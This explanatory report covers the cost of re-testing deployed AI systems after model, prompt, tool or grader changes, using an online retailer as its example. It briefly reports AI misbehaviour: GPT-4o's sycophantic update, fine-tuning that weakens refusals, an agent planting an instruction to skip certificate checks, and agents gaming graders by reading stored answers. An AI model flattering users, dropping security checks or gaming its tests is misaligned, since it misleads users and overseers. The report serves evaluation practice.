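# The recurring cost of re-evaluating safety when deployed AI systems change

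## What changes in a deployed AI system, and why earlier safety results may lapse

Organisations usually test an AI system before deploying it, but the system keeps changing afterwards. Re-evaluation means testing its behaviour again because something in it has changed. Each round takes computing and staff time and can delay a release, and these costs recur with further changes.

The example throughout is an online retailer with a customer-service assistant. The retailer is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use. It does not own the language model that writes the answers. A *vendor* runs that model on its own computers, and the retailer's software sends it each customer's question over the internet and receives an answer. Engineers call this a *hosted model*. The retailer has added a *system prompt* with standing instructions about tone and policy. It has also written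 a *harness*, the code that gives the model those instructions and controls which tools it can use, such as order look-up. A store of documents supplies facts about products and returns.

Before launch, the retailer tested the assistant with 1,000 conversations. Many checked that it quoted the returns policy correctly. Others checked that it was safe: that it didn't give one customer's address to another, and that it passed anyone who mentioned suicide to a member of staff. A set of test cases like these, kept with their scoring rules for reuse, is called an *evaluation suite*.

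Safety results describe the system as it was when tested. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from an AI governance research group, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Under this approach, an evaluation stays valid until the next update, when the evaluators start again. This fits a model on its own fairly well, but the retailer's assistant has more parts that can change. A change in any of them can cause a *regression*, a behaviour that was acceptable before the change and is worse after it.

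### The kinds of change

For changes that the retailer makes itself, the table gives the rhythm one might expect of an ordinary online shop, not a measured average.

| Change | In the retailer's assistant | Who makes it | How often | What the deployer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The retailer moves to the vendor's latest model | Vendor releases, deployer adopts | Every few months | The vendor announces it |
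| Silent update | The vendor alters the model or its servers behind the same name | Vendor | Unknown from outside | Nothing, unless behaviour visibly shifts |
| Fine-tuning | The retailer trains the model further on its past chats | Deployer | Occasionally, and again for a new model | The training data, but not the side effects |
| Prompt edit | A manager adds a line about holiday returns | Deployer | Weekly or more | Its own edits, if someone logs them |
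| New tool or harness | The assistant gains the power to issue refunds | Deployer or a software supplier | With each software release | Usually the full change |
| Refreshed documents or data | New prices and policies enter the document store | Deployer, often through an automatic feed | Daily | The feed's owner knows; the testers may not |
| Shift in users | Customers start asking about debt or illness | Nobody in particular | Gradually | Only what staff learn from reading conversations |

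New versions can follow one another quickly. Among the update pairs in Sheng and Lu (2026), *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Llama 3.1 came out three months after Llama 3, and Qwen2.5 three months after Qwen2. A deployer can often delay an update by staying on a *pinned version*, a named version that stays unchanged and available until the vendor withdraws it, but the delay may be short. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 commentary, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that OpenAI kept its fixed snapshots for only a few months.

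Silent updates are hard to count because the deployer sees only the answers. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, report that a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected a change in the vendor's infrastructure, but their trial used only 25 prompts with three to five runs each, so ordinary randomness could also explain the failure. The evidence is stronger in other cases. Anthropic acknowledged serving faults in 2025 that degraded answers while the interface stayed the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

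Problems with refreshed documents are easier to fix than problems in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Looking up a document doesn't change the weights, so if a document causes harm, the retailer can delete it. Oxford AIGI notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Some newer systems also make lasting changes to themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use experience to revise their own prompts, memories, tools and workflows. It describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one AI agent was assigned to improve another. Contaminated test tasks led the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip the check on a website's security certificate. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks,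 even after further rounds on clean tests. A deployer that logs only its own edits would have no record of such a change.

### How a better average can hide regressions

Suppose the vendor releases a new model and the retailer runs its 1,000 tests on both versions. The old one gets 900 right and the new one 920, so the new version looks better by two points. That total is compatible with very different histories. The new version may have corrected 20 old mistakes and changed nothing else. Or it may have corrected 60 and failed 40 cases that the old version handled properly:

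900 + 60 − 40 = 920

Those 40 cases are *negative flips*, which the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by all test cases, here 40/1,000, or 4%. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%, so published rates are comparable only when they use the same denominator.

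The average also gives every case equal weight. If the assistant now reads out a stranger's address in five of the 40 cases, the retailer's product is more dangerous even though its score is higher.

An update can raise a model's overall score while making it worse on many individual questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested successive versions of two small open models on 2,000 exam-style questions, asking each question ten times to separate real change from chance. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points overall, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 beat Qwen 2.5 by 2.8 points, doing reliably better on 15.3% and worse on 12.7%. The Qwen result is weaker evidence than the Llama result, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorations as the Qwen pair showed. On the Llama pair, asking each question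 only once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed.

A modest update is no safer in this respect. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips where the average gain between versions was smaller.

Replacing a component outside the model can also undo earlier successes. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a keyword search engine with more modern retrievers, the components that select documents for a model to read. On one set of 3,452 questions, one replacement raised the number with a relevant passage in the top ten results from 1,600 to 2,959. It fixed 1,422 earlier failures but lost 63 earlier successes. On a smaller set of financial questions, the same replacement lost 38 of 306 earlier successes, about one in eight. Losing a passage does not always lead to a wrong answer, but some of the answers did get worse in a limited check.

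Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign of these flips, such as low confidence from the new model or a large shift in its probabilities, across six update pairs and six benchmarks. No signal worked for every task and every update. The retailer therefore cannot rely on the new model's confidence to find the 40 broken cases and has to test for them.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known measurement of drift in a hosted model is now old, but it still shows how easily one can misread a change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. When GPT-4 was asked whether each of 1,000 whole numbers was prime, half of which were, its accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the same as guessing. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its answers that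 ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Less of the code ran because its format had changed. The June version had started wrapping its code in quotation marks that display neatly on a web page but stop a program from running. Once Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems, against 52% for March, so the code itself had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticized the paper's first version for checking whether the code ran but not whether it was correct.

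They also objected that the first version tested only prime numbers. Their own trial with 500 composite numbers suggested that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", with neither doing the arithmetic. The later experiment partly addresses this objection because it used equal numbers of primes and composites. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on that test, and the March version scored 84%. The June version, however, did label almost every number composite.

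Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does with a given prompt. Regular fine-tuning mostly alters behaviour. They accept that the difference matters little to a deployer, because software that expects bare code breaks either way. A change in output format can also help the deployer. When run in LangChain, a widely used harness, GPT-4 answered 1.2% of multi-step questions correctly in March and 37.8% in June. In at least one of the March failures, the model had found the right answer but the harness could not parse it.

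The two models' safety changed in opposite directions. Of 100 sensitive questions that a model should decline, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June. The GPT-3.5 figures are small, but a retailer using that model would have been wrong to assume that the newer version refused more of them.

### Harmless fine-tuning and weaker refusals

When deployers fine-tune a model for their own tasks, they can also disturb its unrelated behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. The researchers then fine-tuned two models for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, public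 datasets of everyday instructions not designed to cause harm.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Adding 1,000 examples of proper refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 22.1%, still four times the starting figure. Refusals weakened more for some kinds of request than others, with malware and fraud among the most consistently affected, so a test suite without those topics could have missed much of the damage.

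Both models are long out of date. In October 2026, Kaplan studied the problem again with two newer open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, training them on medical advice and varying the subtly harmful share from none to all. Training on harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more likely to comply with harmful requests. Correct advice changed their behaviour far less, which is more reassuring than the 2023 results, though tests of two small models on one narrow subject do not show how today's largest systems would respond. The shift was concentrated in particular behaviours, so a single score across all the questions would have hidden it.

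Qwen can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. A retailer that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off has made a change that its test results do not cover. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

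### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Re-evaluation can also happen on schedule, produce good results and still miss a regression. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

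OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user trial and later called that the wrong decision.

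OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's excessive flattery was clear, and that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had combined several adjustments, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

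This was a routine release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it did not announce this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update would probably have passed the same tests again. The suite lacked a test for the problem, so OpenAI began adding one to its release process.

OpenAI also found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, a use that had not been a primary focus of its safety work. This shift made flattering answers riskier without any change to the software.

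## What one round of re-evaluation costs in computing

Vendors charge for a hosted model by the *token*, a word or part of a word. They set one price for the text that a customer sends in and a higher one for the text that the model writes. The computing bill for one round of re-evaluation follows from a short formula:

cost = test cases × repeats × (tokens per run × price + grading cost)

A run is one attempt at one test case. Input and output tokens have different prices, so "tokens per run × price" is the sum of two products. Testers repeat each case because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Grading means deciding whether the answer passed. A few lines of code can check the amount of a refund, but judging whether a reply to a distressed customer was safe takes a person or another language model. The formula leaves out the cost of staff time spent writing the tests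 and reading the results.

### The retailer's bill at late-2026 prices

For a short safety test, Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, recorded about 600 input tokens and 300 output tokens per answer. An AI grader then used about 800 tokens of input and 100 of output to label the answer safe or unsafe. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI lists the same rates for GPT-6 Sol. If Sonnet 5.5 both answers and grades, one run costs about two-thirds of a cent:

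answer: (600 × $2 + 300 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0042

grading: (800 × $2 + 100 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0026

The retailer's 1,000 test conversations, each run ten times, would cost $68.

Testing costs more when the assistant can act. An *agent run* is one complete attempt at a task of many steps, such as finding an order, checking the returns policy and issuing a refund. Each step is a new request to the model, and the harness usually resends the whole history with each one. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction-finance tasks, about 97% of the tokens were input for this reason. Its 40 tasks, attempted five times each, used 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, or about 49,500 and 1,500 per run. On Sonnet 5.5 such a run costs 11.4 cents. If the grader reads a 10,000-token record of the run and writes 200 tokens, grading adds 2.2 cents. The total is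 13.6 cents, 20 times the price of a short answer.

The table applies the same token counts to four Claude models, with 1,000 cases, ten repeats and Sonnet 5.5 as the grader throughout.

| Model under test | Price per million tokens, input / output | 10,000 short answers | 10,000 agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $28 | $277 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $68 | $1,360 |
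| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $110 | $2,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $194 | $4,780 |

Grading a short answer from Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the four models, costs about 12 times as much as producing it. A deployer that moves to a cheaper model may therefore cut its test bill much less than its running costs.

The short-answer figures are for a bare question, but the retailer's assistant also receives its system prompt and the documents it looks up. If those add 5,000 tokens, each answer on Sonnet 5.5 costs another cent, and the 10,000 runs cost $168 instead of $68. Discounts can offset much of this. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait, and on Sonnet 5.5 it charges a twentieth of the usual input price for text it has recently processed and stored. Stored text saves the most on agent runs because each step repeats what came before. If 40,000 of the 49,500 input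 tokens came from storage, the model's share of the run's cost would fall from 11.4 cents to about 4.3. Step-by-step reasoning raises the cost, since vendors charge for it as output.

### What large evaluations have cost

The best-documented cost of testing agents comes from a Princeton-led project. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The runs tested nine models on nine public benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. After the project had added more evaluations, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) counted about $46,000 for 242 evaluations on the leaderboard and broke the cost down by benchmark. In the table, one evaluation means one agent attempting every task in a benchmark, usually once.

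| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published computational results | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
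| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes faults in real software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The customer-service benchmark most closely resembles the retailer's assistant. Its median cost of 44 cents per task is about three times the 13.6 cents estimated above, though the leaderboard lists older models at older prices. At 44 cents each, the retailer's 10,000 agent runs would cost $4,400.

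Within each benchmark, cost varies mostly with the model, the harness and the number of tokens the agent may use. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to test Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness and $171 to test GPT-5 in another, and their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Because both the model and the harness changed, the comparison cannot show which caused the ninefold gap in cost, though Kapoor and colleagues attribute it to the harness. They did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

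Newer benchmarks show the same spread. Running *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, cost $3,272 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 85, and $44 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 74. One pass through the 500 tasks of *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) cost $12.50 with GLM-5.2 and $141 with GPT-5.5. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* estimated more than $600 for Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness and left Anthropic's models out for lack of money. Letting Opus 4.8 work in its own harness, where it can start further agents to help, raised the price to $1,658. A deployer that replaces its harness may change its testing costs even if it keeps the same model and test cases.

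Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones, because an agent that cannot solve a task tends to keep trying. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests agents on translating advanced mathematics into computer-checkable form, needed $125,606 for 3,069 runs. Unsuccessful runs accounted for 61.8% of that. The 59 tasks that none of the nine models solved cost nearly $30,000.

Most of these figures cover a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI company's community blog, estimates that eight repeats would raise the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's bill to about $320,000. That figure is the original $40,000 multiplied by eight rather than recorded spending, and it covers nine models, whereas a deployer usually re-tests one. Eight repeats of the airline benchmark at its median price would cost $176.

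### What safety tests cost

The benchmarks above measure capability, whereas the retailer's safety tests mostly measure behaviour, such as whether the assistant refuses to reveal an address. Many of these tests end after one short answer, so they use far less computing.

Broadwater estimated that testing a model on 225 harmful prompts costs $0.06 with three answers per prompt and $0.95 with 50. Both figures include the cost of an AI grader, but they are based on small or older models and low prices. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tested whether emotional wording sways models that should be applying rules, reports that 16,564 calls to eight models cost $5.35.

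Safety tests of agents cost more, though the range is wide. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports 2.9 to 3.7 cents per episode with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.2 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol, close to the 4.3 cents estimated above for a run that makes heavy use of stored text. At 3 cents, 10,000 episodes would cost $300. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety and security of several agents working together, reports $40.76 for 50 samples of one coding task, or 82 cents per sample. Almost all of the $40.76 was for model use, and the rest was for 2.5 hours on a rented machine. The whole project cost $7,974, including unpublished runs.

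Long conversations also add to the computing required because another model has to play the user. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI auditor held conversations of up to 30 turns with each fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, and a judge model scored the transcripts. The protocol used 100 starting instructions for each of 15 kinds of failure, or 1,500 conversations per version. Each conversation requires tokens for the auditor, the model under test and the judge.

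Grading an evaluation run can cost more than the run itself. Hugging Face describes PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce a research paper. One attempt cost about $400 in model use. Grading it against the benchmark's long checklist cost $66 with a small reasoning model and would have cost about $830 with a larger one.

Some capability tests are also safety tests. A government may want to know whether a model can break into computer networks, and testing this requires hard tasks and long runs. *SecProbe* (2026), a set of cybersecurity tasks for coding agents, budgets about $5,000 to run 353 tasks once on nine models in two harnesses, or about 79 cents per run. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that benchmarks that can test models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build as larger tests use more computing. The retailer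 has little need for such tests, and its bill depends much more on how many ordinary conversations it has to check.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

The price of doing the same work has fallen quickly. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. With Anthropic's smallest models, for example, the tokens in one full round of *CFAgentBench* cost about $12 at Claude Haiku 4.5's prices and $1.14 at Haiku 5.5's. But a deployer has to test the model it uses, so it gets this saving only if it adopts the cheaper model. A retailer that always moves to the most capable model will see its costs fall more slowly, if at all.

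Newer models may also use more tokens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting cost $3.76 per task on the firm's index, against $3.14 for Fable 5. Anthropic had cut the price of stored text by three-quarters, but the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5. Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task at the next-lower setting. A retailer that upgrades at the highest setting could therefore pay more for the same tests despite the price cut.

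Agents are also taking on longer tasks, which need more tokens. According to *More compute, more capability*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model the institute tested could finish a simulated network attack, estimated to take a human expert 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. On Sonnet 5.5, 30 million input tokens cost $60 at full price and $3 if nearly all of them come from storage.

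A small token budget can make a model look less capable than it is. Raising one recent model's limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended the tasks it could usually complete from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. An early cut-off could also mislead the retailer, if the assistant passes a safety test only because the run ended before the step where it would have gone wrong. With very large budgets, as AISI notes elsewhere, testers pay for tokens that reveal nothing new. The gains also vary by subject. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming, so customer-service conversations may not need budgets as large as those for security tests.

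Published forecasts of evaluation costs are rough and mostly concern the most advanced systems. Cottier suggested that timely and thorough evaluation of new capabilities might cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year", but showed no calculation. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) used a simulation. In its data, doubling the time a person needs for a task roughly doubled the cost of an agent's attempt. Bova assumed that the length of task AI systems can handle doubles every seven months, the trend in early 2025. At constant token prices, the hardest useful tests would then become about 3.3 times as expensive each year. AISI has since estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks. At that rate, the cost would rise almost sixfold each year.

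Bova's simulation mainly examined how a tight budget affects evaluation. Evaluators with too little money dropped the hardest tasks first. If they then relied on a weighted percentage of tasks solved, they noticed dangerous capabilities late or not at all. The delay disappeared when they fitted a curve relating task length to success and used it to estimate the model's limit. A better statistical method can make up for some of the missing tests, at least in a simulation where success declines smoothly as tasks get longer, but safety failures such as leaking an address may not follow such a curve.

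### How many clean tests support a safety claim

A suite's price depends on its size, and the right size depends on the claim the deployer wants to make. Suppose the retailer wants to show that its assistant reveals a customer's address in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. It runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of that clean result is

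(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To support a claim that *p* is under 1 in 1,000, the retailer needs about 3,000 clean tests. Its existing 1,000 support only a claim of under 3 in 1,000. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, it could pass all 1,000 tests and still leak up to 300 times a month.

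If one test produces a leak, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the retailer needs about 4,700 tests to stay under 1 in 1,000. It also has to set the number of tests in advance. If it adds tests only after seeing a failure and stops when the numbers look good, the result will appear stronger than it is.

At the earlier Sonnet 5.5 prices, 3,000 short answers cost about $20 and 3,000 agent runs about $408. Supporting a claim of under 1 in 10,000 costs ten times as much, about $204 for short answers and $4,080 for agent runs. The cost of computing is therefore not a great obstacle to a strong claim about short answers, but it starts to matter for agents, especially if the retailer repeats the evaluation with every update.

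The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that each one adds new information. Asking ten questions 300 times each produces 3,000 runs, which measure how reliably the assistant handles those ten questions but provide little evidence about how it will handle the questions customers ask next. To learn about other situations, the retailer has to write or collect new questions.

### Comparing two versions

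After an update, the retailer mostly wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. Rare failures make that hard to see. Suppose the old version fails in 1% of cases and the new one in 2%. If the retailer tests each version on a separate random sample, the standard formula for the number of tests per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% *power*. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, the retailer needs about 2,300 tests per version, and would still miss a true doubling of the failure rate one time in five. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1% to 1.5%, takes about 7,700 tests per version.

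Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce these numbers. With separate samples, one version may look worse only because it happened to receive more of the difficult conversations. Shared cases prevent this, and the retailer needs to count only the cases on which the versions disagree: the negative flips described earlier and the old failures that the new version has corrected.

Suppose the new version fails on every case the old one failed, plus another 1%. About 800 shared cases then give the same 80% power, roughly a third of the 2,300. At 13.6 cents per agent run, testing both versions would cost about $218 instead of $630. This is close to the best case. If the two versions failed on unrelated cases, pairing would save almost nothing. *Alignment Forecasting* pairs conversations by giving the auditor the same 1,500 starting points for every version and reporting the average difference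 within each pair. The conversations can diverge after that, so the pairs match less closely than two answers to the same question.

The saving applies only to the total. If the retailer wants separate results for privacy, self-harm and refunds, each category needs enough cases of its own. Checking many categories also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 unrelated categories and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one alarm is 64% even if nothing has changed.

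### How much identical runs differ

Chance variation between runs can easily look like a regression. In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026), an engineer at the software company Verne, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the same 150 mathematics problems ten times in one day. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, even though the model, prompts, settings and provider stayed the same. Ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs differed by at least three points, so a rule that treats a three-point drop as a regression would have misread 22% of the comparisons. A paired test on the individual problems produced no false positives.

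The experiment used temperature 0.7, which makes the model's word choices moderately random. At temperature 0, where the model should nearly always choose the likeliest next word, the range shrank to 0.67 points, but the model's answer to one problem still changed across five runs. If the retailer lowered the temperature only for the tests, it would be testing a setting that its customers never encounter.

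More repeats and more cases both reduce the noise. When Arnob's test ran each of 150 problems once, it could reliably detect only changes of at least 8.15 points. Five repeats lowered that threshold to 3.6 points, and 500 problems with ten repeats lowered it to 1.4. That last setup takes 5,000 runs instead of 150, or about 33 times as much computing. These figures are for a small model doing school mathematics, so the retailer should measure its own noise by running its current version twice before it tests a new one.

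Repeating a prompt matters for safety because some failures are intermittent. If a prompt makes the assistant reveal an address 5% of the time, three attempts have a 14% chance of exposing the problem and 50 attempts have a 92% chance. Broadwater gave four models 90 risky prompts and found that estimates of the failure rate settled after roughly 20 to 50 answers per prompt.

Broadwater also reports that two small models scored almost the same, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1, in a test with three answers per prompt, but failed in 7.8% and 19.5% of cases with 100 answers per prompt. Repetition alone cannot explain the worse results, because more answers make an average more precise but do not systematically lower it. On the same scale, the 100-answer results imply a score of about 0.88 for the weaker model, so a difference in test setup or grading probably contributed.

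Agents can be less consistent still. Hugging Face cites a result on τ-bench, the family of customer-service tasks that includes the airline benchmark, in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. If the agent had had the same 60% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on fewer than 2% of them. It must have handled some tasks reliably and failed others often, so a test budget has to cover a variety of tasks as well as repeated attempts at each.

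### When the grader changes

An AI grader is a model, and its vendor can update or withdraw it. A new grader can make an unchanged assistant look worse. Suppose the retailer's assistant gives 10 unsafe answers in 1,000. The old grader catches eight of them and wrongly flags 10 safe ones, so it reports 18 failures. A stricter new grader catches nine and wrongly flags 30, so it reports 39. The reported failure rate more than doubles, although the assistant has not changed. A more lenient grader would instead hide a real regression.

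Comparing two versions of the assistant on the same cases does not solve this if a different grader marked each version. The retailer can keep its grader on a pinned version, as Broadwater did with a dated release of GPT-4o mini, but it will have to switch when the vendor withdraws that version. It can then use the new grader to mark both the old assistant's saved answers and the new assistant's answers. This way it pays only for grading, about $26 for 10,000 short answers at the prices used here. If the two graders disagree, the retailer can check whether the new one is more accurate by testing both on a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled.

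The code around the grader can distort scores too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI judge that rated software from 1 to 5. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones, and in one round it replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, and the code silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because the human average was near 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the broken instructions as an improvement. In another case, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, while their true success rate was 68%.

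Kapoor and colleagues lost money to a similar fault. They had already paid for runs on the airline benchmark when an analysis of the logs showed that one harness included actual test cases among its worked examples, so they had to discard the results.

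## What organisations spend in staff time and delay

At the prices used above, 10,000 agent runs on Sonnet 5.5 cost the retailer $1,360 in computing. If an hour of staff time costs $100, the same money would pay for less than two days of one person's work. A re-evaluation after a major change usually takes more staff time than that, because people have to write test cases, decide which answers are acceptable, read the failures, repair prompts that no longer work and approve the release. Until they finish, customers go without any improvement the change would bring.

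### Writing and labelling test cases

Tursio, a company whose software turns plain-language questions into database queries, built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI later gave a year's notice that it would withdraw the model. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI withdrew with only three months' notice, so the company had to move again, to GPT-4.1. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how these moves led Tursio to build tests it could reuse for later moves.

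Building that set took skilled work because whoever wrote a question had to understand the data behind it. Tursio's existing tests covered only the questions its product already handled, so the staff wrote 110 more, drawing on hundreds of real workloads. The easy questions combined basic database operations, the moderate ones reworded them, and the hard ones left part of the request unstated. Software could draft some of the questions, but a person still had to check that each one made sense.

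The retailer would also have to keep its old tests up to date. If it extends the returns period from 30 days to 60 for the holidays, the tests will mark correct answers as wrong until someone changes the expected answer.

Someone also has to grade a sample of answers by hand to check whether the automated grader can be trusted. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for call-centre staff. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has more than a dozen other products that use language models, and has had to replace models about once a year. Casey and colleagues call a fully manual evaluation "prohibitively expensive" at that pace, so they had three assessors grade only 146 answers and used the results to measure the accuracy of several automated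 graders.

The three assessors sometimes disagreed. When a customer asked how long a bank should take to respond to a reported problem with a cash withdrawal, the system gave the ten-day limit for a provisional refund but left out the 45-day limit for the investigation. One assessor called the answer correct and two called it incomplete. The assessors had to discuss such cases and write rules for them. In another case, one assessor had misread the source. At three minutes per judgement, judging 146 answers takes the three assessors about 22 hours in total, before any discussion. Verint can reuse the labels for later models, so most of this work is needed only the first time. But 25 of the answers could not be used to test a grader, because too few of them were wrong to show whether it would catch an error.

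### Reading failures and repairing prompts

Even the best of Verint's automated graders left people a lot to read. On questions about customer-service documents, it accepted 5 of 14 wrong answers and rejected 3 of 40 correct ones. If the retailer's grader had the same error rates and its new model got 920 of 1,000 tests right, the grader would flag about 120 answers, of which 69 would be correct and 51 wrong. It would pass another 29 wrong answers. Reading the flagged answers at ten minutes each would take 20 hours, and staff would also have to read a sample of the passed answers to find any of the 29. These error rates are rough because they rest on only 14 wrong answers, and the same grader did better on a set of general-knowledge questions.

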